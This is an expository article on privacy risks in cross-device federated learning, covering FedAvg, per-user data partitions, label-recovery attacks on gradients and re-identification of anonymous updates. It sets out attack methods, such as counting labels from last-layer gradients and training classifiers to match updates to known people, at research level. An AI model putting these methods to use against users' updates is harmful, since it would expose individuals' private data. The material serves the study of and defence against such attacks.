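# Privacy risks of cross-device federated learning with data grouped by user

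## How cross-device federated learning groups data by user

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. A central server sends out the current model, and each party improves it on its own data and sends back only the change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They intended it for phones and tablets, which hold their owners' photographs and everything the owners type, including passwords. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple for personalised speech recognition in Siri.

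A device that takes part in training is a client, and the change to the model that it sends back is its update. The privacy case for federated learning rests on the update containing less information than the raw data behind it. McMahan and colleagues argue that it can never contain more and will generally contain much less. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how much information the update does contain. That amount matters more on personal devices than elsewhere, because a phone usually belongs to one person and computes its update from that person's data alone.

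### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, describes how a round usually works. The server picks a cohort, the clients that will train in that round, from the devices eligible at that moment. A phone might be eligible when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen devices download a training program and the model's current parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each device runs the program on its local data, gets slightly different parameters and returns the difference. The server averages the differences, applies the average to its own copy of the model and begins again with a new cohort. For phones, the survey gives order-of-magnitude figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 100,000 to 10 million devices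 contributing to one model over one to ten days.

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It weights each client by the number of examples the client holds. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020), in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, write it in terms of updates instead of whole models, and apart from a change of sign their version is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \gamma \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_k - w_t .$$

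Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $w_k$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the client's number of examples, $n$ is the cohort's total, and $\gamma$ is a step size that the server chooses. With $\gamma = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

FedSGD and FedAvg differ in how the client gets from $w_t$ to $w_k$. In FedSGD, the client computes a single gradient over all its data and takes one step in the opposite direction. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the error fastest. In FedAvg, the client takes several such steps on small batches and sends the server only the net result. A client that makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps, so FedSGD is the special case where $E = 1$ and $B = n_k$.

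Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which estimates the length of a text message in words, and the server's current value is 4. Phone A holds 10 messages that average 12 words, phone B holds 30 that average 6, and phone C holds 60 that average 2. With squared error and a suitable learning rate, each local step moves $w$ halfway towards the phone's own average. After one step (FedSGD), the phones' values of $w$ are 8, 5 and 3, so their updates are +4, +1 and −1. The average update, weighted by number of messages, is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, and the server's new value is 4.1. If each phone instead takes two steps (FedAvg), the updates are +6, +1.5 and −1.5, and the new value is 4.15. The true average over all 100 messages is 4.2.

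The new model reveals almost nothing about phone A, but anyone who knows the starting value and the learning rate can use A's update of +4 to calculate the average of A's messages, which is 4 + 4/0.5 = 12. The two-step update takes only slightly more work and gives the same average, 4 + 6/0.75 = 12. Real models have millions of parameters and the inversion is seldom this easy, but the update depends on the client's data in the same way.

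FedAvg is preferred over FedSGD because it needs less communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model on 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients, with 200 clients in each round. FedSGD needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy, while FedAvg needed 35. The difference between the two algorithms also matters for privacy research, because some of the strongest attacks work on the single gradient of FedSGD, including the image-recovery attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026). Success against FedSGD does not by itself show that an attack would work as well against FedAvg.

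### Phones and institutions as clients

Hospitals have used federated learning to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors. Researchers call this the cross-silo setting, and they call training across phones the cross-device setting. Avent and colleagues give typical numbers of 2 to 100 clients for cross-silo training and up to 10 billion for cross-device training. Institutions are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round. Phones connect and disconnect, and 5% or more of a cohort may drop out before a round ends.

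For privacy, whose data each client holds matters more than the number of clients. Granqvist, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on *pfl-research*, Apple's software for simulating federated training, that an institution stores the data of many users. A hospital's update therefore combines its patients' data before it is sent. An attacker who traces that anonymous update to its source identifies the hospital, while tracing an update in cross-device learning identifies a person, because each client holds one user's data.

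Avent and colleagues describe a cross-device system as one in which the server cannot address clients individually and each client will probably take part only once in a training task. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi consider some reconstruction attacks unworkable across devices because they need several rounds with the same client. This protection is only partial, however. Google's earlier system for Gboard, its Android keyboard, let a phone contribute again after a fixed interval. Daly and colleagues (2026) give 144 hours as an example.

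In cross-device federated learning, every example stays on the device where it arose, so the training data are divided into one part per person, called the user partition. In a data centre, by contrast, an engineer can shuffle the examples and distribute them evenly across machines. The user partition makes the data non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. Let $f(w)$ be the model's average error over all the data and $F_k(w)$ its error on client $k$. If examples were assigned to clients at random, $F_k(w)$ would equal $f(w)$ on average, but McMahan and colleagues warn that under a user partition $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. They treat this as an obstacle to training, but it also gives an observer an opportunity, because clients with different data change the model in different ways.

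### What real user partitions look like

*FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022), a dataset that Apple researchers assembled from Flickr, is the most detailed public source on how photographs are distributed across users. It has 429,078 images from 51,414 users. Most users have between 1 and 10 images, but the 2.3% with the most images have as many as all the others combined. Those roughly 1,200 users average about 180 images each, while the other 50,000 average about four.

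The users' photos also differ in appearance and content. Users own different cameras and choose different settings, which directly affects the pixels. They photograph what interests them, and the same kind of object looks different in another climate or country. Human annotators labelled the images with 17 coarse and 1,628 fine categories. The most common coarse label, "structure", applies to photos from 87% of users, and the rarest, "religion", to photos from 1.4%. Of the fine labels, 1,255 apply to photos from fewer than one user in a thousand, so one rare subject can narrow the possible users to a few dozen.

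In *FLAIR*, however, Song and colleagues took the images labelled "structure" and found that each user's average colour histogram was only slightly further from that of the whole population than the histograms of random groups with the same numbers of images. Most of the difference in colour therefore came from users having few photographs, not from personal style. A colour histogram is a crude measure, though, and a neural network responds to much finer features.

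Other datasets also keep their real users, and they vary a good deal in how much each client holds:

| Dataset | One client is | Clients | Examples | Average per client | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | a Flickr user | 51,414 | 429,078 photographs | 8 | Song and colleagues |
| iNaturalist-User-120k | an amateur naturalist | 9,275 | 120,300 photographs | 13 | Hsu and colleagues |
| Landmarks-User-160k | a Wikipedia contributor | 1,262 | 164,172 photographs | 130 | Hsu and colleagues |
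| Social-network posts | an author | over 500,000 | 10 million posts | about 20 | McMahan and colleagues |

The average for landmarks is high partly because Hsu and colleagues kept only users with at least 30 images of five or more landmarks. Two older image collections, FEMNIST and the federated version of CelebA, are also common. FEMNIST groups handwritten characters by writer. CelebA groups photographs by the celebrity they show, so each client represents the person pictured rather than the photographer.

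Most experiments use none of these and instead divide a standard image collection, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), into artificial clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit and divided it so that most of 100 clients had only two digits. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random because it has no natural users. Hsu, Qi and Brown's *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) offered a way to adjust how much clients differ. Their method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the mixes vary. As $\alpha$ decreases from a large value toward zero, the clients go from being nearly identical to having hardly any classes in common.

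*Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this recipe is still the usual one, and it varies only the labels. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small everyday images, among 20 clients, once by Dirichlet labels with $\alpha = 0.1$ and once by clustering images that look alike. The clients' label mixes diverged to a similar extent, with scores of 0.57 and 0.67. But on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the label split scored 49 and the clustered split 201, compared with 13 for a purely random division. This suggests that varying only the labels leaves out much of the possible difference between clients' images, though the clusters are not people, so the comparison does not show how far apart real users are. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated training, Nguyen,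 Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) write that real client partitions also have a long tail of client sizes, features and labels that vary together, and traces of how each client acquired its data. They recommend natural partitions as the main test, with artificial ones for controlled comparison.

Their concern is accuracy and training speed, but the choice matters at least as much for privacy tests. An artificial CIFAR client doesn't correspond to a real person, so an experiment can measure whether an attacker recovers the pictures but not whether the attacker recognises anybody. Tests of whether an attacker can tell clients apart can understate the risk with a random split, which leaves almost no differences to find, or overstate it with a two-digit split, which makes clients very easy to separate. Reconstruction from a gradient tends to get harder as more images contribute to it, and the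 CIFAR clients of 2016 had 500 training images each, whereas a typical FLAIR user has a handful. The number of clients also matters, because picking one update out of 100 is much easier than picking one out of 50,000. Granqvist and colleagues counted 162 recent conference papers with federated simulations and found that 142 reported results on 1 to 100 clients and only six went beyond 1,000.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many reconstruction results depend on simplified architectures or idealised training conditions that differ substantially from those in modern deployments. FLAIR also does not fully represent a camera roll, because its makers removed every image with a visible face or an identifiable body. That was the right decision for a public release, but it excludes the photographs that people would least like to see reconstructed.

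### Who could look, and at what

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about users from whatever it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this attacker as unable to write and deploy new code on the server but able to store and analyse all incoming data. In plain FedAvg, the server receives each individual update and knows the model from which each client started, which is the information the calculation about phone A required. McMahan and colleagues had already described a starker case in a footnote, in which the model's input is a tally of words and the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user entered. Averaging does not require knowing who sent each update, so updates need not carry a name, and the server may hold a revealing update without knowing whose it is.

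A malicious server sees the same messages and can also tamper with training. It might send out a model with weights set to make individual examples stand out in the gradient. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, such manipulation is often easy to detect if someone inspects the model. Google's newest Gboard system changes the server's role by having phones upload encrypted training data that only programs published in advance can process, inside protected hardware.

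Other clients see less than the server does. Each client receives the shared model in the rounds it joins, and other people's contributions reach it only after the server has merged them. A malicious client can also send back false updates.

The engineers who commissioned the training may see a series of intermediate models, perhaps from several runs with different settings. Everyone else sees at most the finished model, which may go out to hundreds of millions of devices. Avent and colleagues distinguish two levels of access to this model. Someone who has partly compromised a device can give the model inputs and read its outputs, while someone with full control of the device can read the model's parameters. Neither sees individual updates, though the parameters are the accumulated result of all the updates.

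Secure aggregation and user-level differential privacy are the two protections that recur throughout the field. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the cohort's updates but no individual update. User-level differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing all of one user's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set amount. In practice it requires noise, and it lowers accuracy on FLAIR. According to Granqvist and colleagues, differential privacy limits what leaks through the finished model, and the two protections together limit what leaks to a server that could otherwise read individual updates.

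## Why one user's update differs from everyone else's

In the text-message example, phone A's update was +4 and phone C's was −1 because their owners write messages of different lengths. In a real model, an update has millions of entries, each reflecting both the owner's habits and chance details of individual photographs or messages. Averaging over many of the owner's examples removes most of the effect of those details but preserves the effect of the habits, so it protects the owner less than it might seem to.

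### What averaging removes

Let $g_{ki}$ be the gradient that example $i$ of user $k$ produces at the current model. It splits into three parts:

$$g_{ki} = \mu + u_k + \varepsilon_{ki}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean gradient over the whole population. The offset $u_k$ is the amount by which user $k$'s gradients differ from $\mu$ on average, so all of that user's examples share it. The noise $\varepsilon_{ki}$ belongs to one example alone and averages out to zero over everything the user might photograph or type. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from one example to the next. In FedSGD the client averages over its $n$ examples and gets

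$$\bar g_k = \mu + u_k + \bar\varepsilon_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar\varepsilon_k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging over $n$ photographs divides the variance of the noise by $n$ but leaves the user's offset $u_k$ unchanged. Each photograph contributes only $1/n$ of the update, while the update as a whole moves closer to $\mu + u_k$. Averaging therefore reveals less about individual photographs and more about the person who took them. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation for its finding that larger batches make shared personal traits easier to infer.

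A server that receives individual updates can estimate $\mu$ by averaging them across the cohort. Subtracting that estimate from a user's update leaves the user's offset plus some noise. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026), a paper on correcting the bias that unusual clients introduce into training, splits each client's gradient into the same three parts. It also subtracts the average over clients and works with the remainder.

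Suppose a model sorts photos into food and everything else. Its last layer computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score includes a bias, a constant added regardless of the photo. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, the gradient for a class's bias is the predicted probability of that class minus the true label, which is 1 if the photo belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Early in training, the model might predict 0.5 for both classes on every photo. A food photo then gives a gradient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the food bias, and any other photo gives 0.5 − 0 = +0.5.

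If 80% of a user's photos show food, the expected average is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3. For a user with 20% food photos, it is +0.3. In both cases, the standard deviation is 0.4 for one photo and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for an average over $n$ photos. Someone who receives an update that is equally likely to come from either user could use the sign of the average to guess which user sent it. The last column below gives the chance that this guess is wrong.

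| Photos per user | Standard deviation | Gap of 0.6 in standard deviations | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 7.5 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 15 | practically zero |

Most FLAIR users have only a handful of photographs, so they belong in the upper rows. In any case, one entry would not identify a person among 50,000, because many people photograph food. But an observer has the whole update, and its other entries contain the user's offset for other subjects and for unnamed features.

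An update can be unusual without being recognisable. The expected squared distance between a user's average gradient and the population mean is $\|u_k\|^2 + \sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ now stands for the noise variance summed over all entries. When a user has few photos, the second term can dominate, as Song and colleagues found with FLAIR's colour histograms. Such a user's update may therefore be far from the mean and still bear little resemblance to an update from the same person's other photos. But if the phone trains twice on the same photos, the noise repeats along with the offset and helps an observer link the two updates.

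A user's examples are also less independent than assumed. Thirty pictures of one wedding reveal little more about a person's habits than three do, so the effective $n$ can be well below the number of files. The average then converges on a value that reflects the user's recent activity, and it matches a later update only to the extent that this activity stays the same.

### Reading labels from the last layer

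The bias gradient for a class, averaged over a user's data, equals the mean predicted probability of that class minus the share of the user's examples in it. In the food example, the first user's gradient is −0.3, so an observer who knows that the model predicts 0.5 for every photo can calculate the user's share of food photos as 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, turned this relation into an attack that recovers which labels a client's data contain and how often each one occurs. They used the weights of the last layer, which multiply the outputs of the layer before it. For a batch of $B$ examples, the gradient for the weights of class $i$ is

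$$\nabla W_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\bigl(p_i(k) - y_i(k)\bigr)\,a(k),$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ for example $k$, $y_i(k)$ is the true label and $a(k)$ is the output of the previous layer. Many networks use functions such as ReLU that never give a negative $a(k)$. If class $i$ is absent from the batch, every $y_i(k)$ is zero and no term in the sum can be negative. A negative gradient therefore proves that the label is present. The reverse does not hold, because confident mistakes on other examples can push the gradient of a present label above zero. In 1,000 trials on batches of handwritten digits, absent labels never gave a negative gradient, while 18% of the gradients were positive even though the label was present.

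Wainakh and colleagues count the labels by adding up the entries of $\nabla W_i$ to get one number per class, $g_i \approx \lambda_i m + s_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the number of examples with label $i$, $m$ is the (negative) change that one example causes, and $s_i$ is a shift due to mistaken predictions. The attack first counts one example of every label with a negative $g_i$ and subtracts $m$ from each of those values. It then removes the estimated shifts. Next, it repeatedly takes the most negative value, counts another example of that label and subtracts $m$ again, until it has counted as many examples as the client has. The server normally knows this number, because FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples.

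Wainakh and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, with batches of 1 to 128 images. Half of each batch came from one class and a quarter from another, to imitate a user with strong preferences. The model was an untrained network with three convolutional layers. An attacker who estimated $m$ and $s_i$ from ten batches of similar images per class recovered more than 98% of the labels under FedSGD, counting repeats. Attackers without such images recovered roughly 75% to 100%. On the digits, the version that uses only the shared gradient finished all the tests in 54 seconds, compared with 17.4 hours for an attack that searches for matching images and labels together.

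How much this reveals depends on what the labels mean. Labels like "structure" and "plant" are fairly harmless, but a diagnosis is not. In next-word prediction, the label is the next word, so recovering the labels reveals words the person typed, though not their order. The bias formula also applies to models like the FLAIR classifier that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

The guarantee about negative gradients fails when the previous layer can produce negative values. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, gave a small digit classifier an activation function that allows them, and the accuracy of Wainakh and colleagues' attack fell from 98% to 6%. Their own attack reads the biases, for which the sign of $a(k)$ does not matter, and recovered every label in both cases. It starts from the expected change in the bias of class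 $j$ after one step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_j] = \frac{\eta}{B}\Bigl(N_j\sum_{n\neq j} S_{j,n} - \sum_{n\neq j} N_n S_{n,j}\Bigr).$$

$N_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$, and $S_{n,j}$ is the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class $j$ when the true class is $n$. The server can estimate the values of $S$ by running the current model on a small auxiliary set. This gives one equation per class with the counts as unknowns, and the attack finds the counts that fit best. Chen and Vikalo used 100 auxiliary images per class, but using only five lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

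Most of these figures come from untrained models. As the predictions improve, $p_i(k) - y_i(k)$ approaches zero and reveals less about the labels. Wainakh and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 750 simulated users with 80 images each. When the model reached about 93% accuracy under FedSGD, their attack still recovered over 60% of the labels, compared with 32% for random guessing. Chen and Vikalo's attack recovered about 80% of the labels when the model had reached 80% accuracy.

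A smaller gradient does not make users proportionally harder to tell apart, because the noise from individual photos shrinks too. If the food model improves until it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every photo, each photo contributes ±0.1 instead of ±0.5. The gap between the two users falls from 0.6 to 0.12, but the standard deviation for one photo falls from 0.4 to 0.08, so the ratio is still 1.5. However, real models are more confident about some photos than others, which adds noise, and a defence that adds noise can hide a small signal more easily.

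Whether the offset fades depends on whether one model can suit everyone. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) compared two pairs of clients over 1,000 rounds. In one pair, the first client held the digits 0 to 4 and the second held 5 to 9. A single model can learn all ten digits, so both clients' updates shrank as training went on. In the other pair, swapped labels meant that the clients had different labels for the same digits. The average of their updates went to zero, but the individual updates stayed large because each one moved the model toward that client's own labels. Next-word prediction has some of this conflict, since two people may finish the same phrase differently and no shared model can be right for both.

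Engineers already use these differences when training models. *Clustered Federated Learning* compares the directions of updates to find clients whose data conflict. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning* (2026) chooses clients partly by the size of their last-layer updates, on the reasoning that a small update means the client's data resemble what the model has already learned.

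### Photographs by the same person

Labels account for only part of the offset. Two people who both photograph food may still differ in their cameras, their kitchens and how close they stand to the plate. In *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning*, Orekondy, Oh and colleagues tested whether a neural network extracts similar features from photographs by the same person. They used 33,051 pictures by 53 Flickr users from the PIPA collection and 317,008 pictures by 327 users from OpenImages. An image-recognition network designed for phones turned each picture into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the researchers scaled to length 1. For each user, they computed the median distance between pairs of the user's own pictures and the median distance from those pictures to random ones.

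For most users in both collections, the distance to random pictures was the larger of the two. The plotted distances lie between about 0.75 and 1, so the difference is modest and a single pair of photos would be weak evidence of a common author. But averaging makes a small, consistent difference easier to detect. The comparison also avoids the problem with FLAIR's histograms, since a median distance between pairs does not grow merely because a user has few pictures. Its main weakness is that Orekondy and colleagues kept only people with at least 100 pictures in PIPA and 500 in OpenImages, far more than most FLAIR users have. Some of the similarity within a collection may also come from several shots of one event.

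An observer can recognise a user from updates only if the user's offset survives training and reappears when the same person's phone trains on different photos. To test this, Orekondy and colleagues split the photos of each of eight PIPA users into two sets, computed updates on each set, and compared how strongly the last layer changed for 19 kinds of object. One user's updates leaned towards ties, televisions and laptops in both sets. Another's leaned towards cars and cups in one set and towards chairs, ties and umbrellas in the other, and the researchers' attack could hardly recognise this person. A third had partly inconsistent preferences but was still easy to recognise, presumably from finer differences than the total change per object. Eight users are too few to estimate how common each case is. Recognition fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each user's data with random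 examples from the pool, which suggests more broadly that the offset matters.

Every layer they tested in their image model gave better than chance recognition, and the last layer was the most informative. In their language models, the most informative layer was the recurrent layer, which tracks the preceding words, for next-word prediction, and the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word, for judging the sentiment of reviews. An embedding layer reveals the user's words, as McMahan and colleagues' tally of words does, because plain gradient steps change only the entries for those words. Withholding the last layer would therefore remove the easiest source of labels but leave the user's offset in the rest of the update.

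### Local steps, unequal data and normalisation

In FedAvg, clients with more data take more local steps. The formula in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) counts an incomplete last batch as a full step. Song and colleagues trained on FLAIR with batches of 16, two passes over each user's data and at most 512 photos per user. With those settings, a user with 4 photos takes 2 steps, a user with 180 takes 24, and a user with 512 takes 64. As long as the steps are small, they all include the same offset, which accumulates, so users with more data send updates with larger norms.

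As the local model adapts to the user's photos, its training steps shrink. If the food model could change only its bias, local training for a user with 80% food photos would stop when the model predicted food with a probability of 0.8, so the final bias would directly reveal the user's share of food photos. Training a full network also changes its other parameters, so the model learns to distinguish the photos as well as to expect more food, and its bias reflects that share less closely.

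Experiments show that training for several local steps before reporting reduces an attacker's accuracy on label counts more than on which labels are present. When clients trained on ten batches before reporting, the accuracy of all versions of Wainakh and colleagues' attack dropped to between 55% and 90%. *GDBR* (2024), a label-recovery attack tested with one, two and four local steps, recovered 81% to 83% of individual labels on handwritten digits after one step and 62% to 67% after several. It identified which labels were present with 90.5% to 98.5% accuracy across all the step counts tested.

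Chen and Vikalo recovered much of the lost detail by simulating the local training. The server has both the model it sent and the model it got back, so it can start with a guess at the label counts, simulate how the client's predictions would have changed during training, and adjust the guess until the simulated training ends where the client's did. With ten local epochs, which their formula treats as one batch each, they recovered between 90% and 100% of individual labels from untrained models. Uneven data did not protect the clients either. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 93% of labels when clients had similar mixes of classes and 96% when the mixes were very uneven, while Wainakh and colleagues' attack fell from 94% to 77%. The simulation requires the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local epochs, which the server's operator would know if it designed the training program.

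Local steps also affect how similar updates are in direction. Researchers measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), FedSGD updates varied widely in direction whether or not the clients' data were IID. FedAvg updates pointed in almost the same direction when the data were IID, and less so when they were not. This fits the three-part split, because taking several local steps averages over more examples and reduces the noise. Clients with the same distribution then have similar updates, and the remaining differences between other clients' updates are more likely to come from their offsets.

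Real users' updates can be much further apart. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word model on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with one client per author. In cohorts of 50, the clients' FedAvg updates were on average almost at right angles to one another. As a result, the length of the averaged update fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the cohort size. The client-specific part of the updates was therefore large, but these measurements don't show how much of it was offset and how much was noise, because two unrelated noise vectors in a model with millions of parameters are also nearly at right angles. Separating offset from noise requires comparing two updates from the same person on different data, as Orekondy and colleagues did.

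Some updates also stand out for their size, and without a limit on update length, the users who send them are the easiest in the cohort to notice. Charles and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters grouped by writer. Accuracy fell by half or more in a single round in none of the runs with 10 writers per round and in 80% of the runs with 800. They attribute these collapses to clients whose data fit the current model so badly that their gradients become enormous. Larger cohorts are more likely to include such clients. Limiting the length of each update stopped the collapses.

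A user with many examples sends a longer, less noisy update that gives a better estimate of the offset. With few examples, the update represents the user poorly, but each photograph accounts for a large share of it. Repeated participation can partly make up for a small dataset if new data arrive between rounds. *Fed-Listing* (2026), an attack on networks that process graphs, collects a client's last-layer changes over many rounds to estimate its mix of labels. The attack is better suited to institutions that take part in every round than to phones that seldom return.

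Batch normalisation can expose the user's average more directly. Many image networks use it to stabilise training by rescaling a layer's outputs with their mean and variance over the current batch, and they keep running averages of these statistics for later use. On a phone, every batch comes from one person, so the running averages summarise that person's photos. A client that uploads them with its parameters reveals this summary without anyone having to infer it from gradients. The rescaling can also weaken the signal in later layers. If all of a user's photos are dark, subtracting the batch mean removes some of the shared darkness.

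Song and colleagues treated the running statistics as sensitive. For models they trained from scratch on FLAIR, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and has no running averages to send. When they started from a model trained on public images, they froze the existing statistics and let clients change only the scale and bias applied after normalisation. Both choices keep the user's running statistics out of the update, but the gradients of the remaining parameters still carry the user's offset.

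## Identifying the person behind an anonymous update

Removing the name from an update does not remove the user's offset, so a server that already holds some of a person's data can try to recognise that person's updates. Researchers call this re-identification or deanonymisation. Orekondy and colleagues first posted the founding study in 2018. They assume an honest-but-curious server that receives individual updates without device identifiers. The server also holds auxiliary data on each target, such as photographs the person has posted publicly or data from an old account.

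### Simulating a target's updates

The server's operator has the training program and a copy of the model from every round, so the operator can repeat what a target's phone would do. Running the program on the target's auxiliary data, starting from the model of round $t$, produces an update that the operator can label with the target's name. Repeating this for many rounds and many targets gives a set of labelled examples. The attacker uses them to train a classifier $f$, which takes an update and returns a probability for each known person. For an unnamed update $\Delta$, the attacker's guess is

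$$\hat u = \arg\max_u \, f_u\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}\right).$$

Dividing an update by its length leaves only its direction. This removes a clue to who sent it, since users with more data tend to send longer updates. To save computation, Orekondy and colleagues also gave the classifier only one layer of each update. For the image models, this was the last layer, which contained 19,000 numbers. The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

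The experiments split each user's data in half between two simulated devices. One sent unnamed updates, and the other held the attacker's half and supplied the labelled updates. The photographs came from PIPA and OpenImages, which the researchers had used to compare users' pictures. They also trained a next-word model on sentences from 55 bloggers with at least 1,000 posts each, and a model to predict star ratings on the texts of 118 Yelp reviewers with at least 500 reviews each.

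The researchers split each user's data either at random or by date. In the split by date, the attacker held the earlier half. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of unnamed updates for which the classifier's first choice was the right person.

| Dataset | Users | Pure chance | Attacker holds a random half | Attacker holds the earlier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA | 53 | 2.0% | 84.7% | 40.0% |
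| OpenImages | 327 | 0.3% | 51.9% | 31.9% |
| Blog | 55 | 1.7% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| Yelp | 118 | 0.8% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

The last column is the better guide to a real attack. A random split can put two pictures of the same party on opposite sides, and the classifier may then recognise the party rather than the person. PIPA has no exact dates, so its photographs were split by album for the last column, which removes much of the same overlap. This cut accuracy on PIPA by more than half. Accuracy hardly changed for the bloggers, perhaps because people's writing style changes more slowly than what they photograph.

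Attacks can exceed these figures. When the attacker held earlier data, a linear support vector machine had higher top-1 accuracy on three of the four datasets, reaching 41.7% on OpenImages and 33.3% on Yelp.

Orekondy and colleagues used average precision to compare real users with clients holding random data. For each user, they ranked all the unnamed updates by how strongly the classifier attributed them to that user. The score is 100 when the user's own updates all come first. The classifier scored 48 times as high as chance with real PIPA users, but only about 1.5 times as high with random data.

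### How much the attacker has to know

The attack still worked to some degree with far less auxiliary data than half of a person's photographs. A single known photograph per user gave an average precision of 13.4 on PIPA, about seven times chance. To reach an average precision of 20, the attacker needed roughly five times as many examples from a blogger as from a PIPA photographer, which the researchers attribute to the weaker signal in a short text.

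The attacker doesn't need the whole update. The final layer of the Yelp model has only 128 parameters and was the least revealing, but even it gave an average precision 21 times as high as chance. The stage of training made little difference, so a classifier trained on early updates could also identify who sent later ones.

All the results in the table come from a closed setting, in which every anonymous update belongs to someone the attacker knows. Orekondy and colleagues also tested an open setting that included strangers. They set aside a third of the users to train the classifier on an extra class, "unknown". As the proportion of known people grew, average precision on PIPA fell from 67 to 43 because the classifier had more people to choose from, but it rose from 3 to 14 times chance. A second attack used a network that takes two updates and estimates whether they come from the same person.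 When none of the people were in its training data, it scored only 1.5 times as high as chance on PIPA and 1.8 times on OpenImages.

Another experiment tested whether an attacker who holds only text could recognise a user whose phone trains on photographs. No suitable dataset existed, so the researchers replaced the attacker's PIPA photographs with captions written by a neural network. They then trained a model to decide whether a set of captions and an update belonged to the same user. It reached an average precision of 76.3, compared with 50 for chance. The captions described the user's own photographs, however, so the result shows only that captions keep enough information about the subjects of the pictures to help link them to an update. The experiment did not test the harder task of matching a person's emails or posts to an update trained on their photographs.

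An attacker can also search for a type of person without having a particular individual in mind. The researchers collected pictures of objects such as guitars or handguns, simulated updates on them and looked for the devices whose real updates were most similar. This method found users with many such pictures, but it also produced mistakes. For example, a search for dumbbells returned somebody who photographed bicycles, probably because both appear alongside other sports equipment. The classifier also identified people slightly more accurately when it was trained to infer traits such as age at the same time.

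### Linking updates across rounds

A server with no auxiliary data can still try to link updates from the same unknown client, usually by comparing updates from different rounds by cosine similarity. This gives the server a history of one person's updates, so a single clue to that person's identity applies to the whole history.

The split of an update into population mean, user offset and noise shows when this should work. Suppose a client trains on $n$ new examples in each of two rounds, and the server subtracts the cohort's average from both updates. Both remainders contain the same offset $u_k$ but different noise, so if the model has changed little in between, their similarity is roughly

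$$\cos \approx \frac{\|u_k\|^2}{\|u_k\|^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The cosine similarity between updates from two clients with unrelated offsets is close to zero. If the noise from one example has a variance of 100 times $\|u_k\|^2$, two updates from the same client have a similarity of about 0.04 with 4 examples per update and 0.5 with 100. Even 0.04 might stand out in a model with a million parameters, because unrelated noise vectors are nearly at right angles. But real gradients vary in far fewer directions, so chance similarities are more common than they would be with independent noise. If the client trains on the same examples both times, the noise repeats too and the similarity approaches 1.

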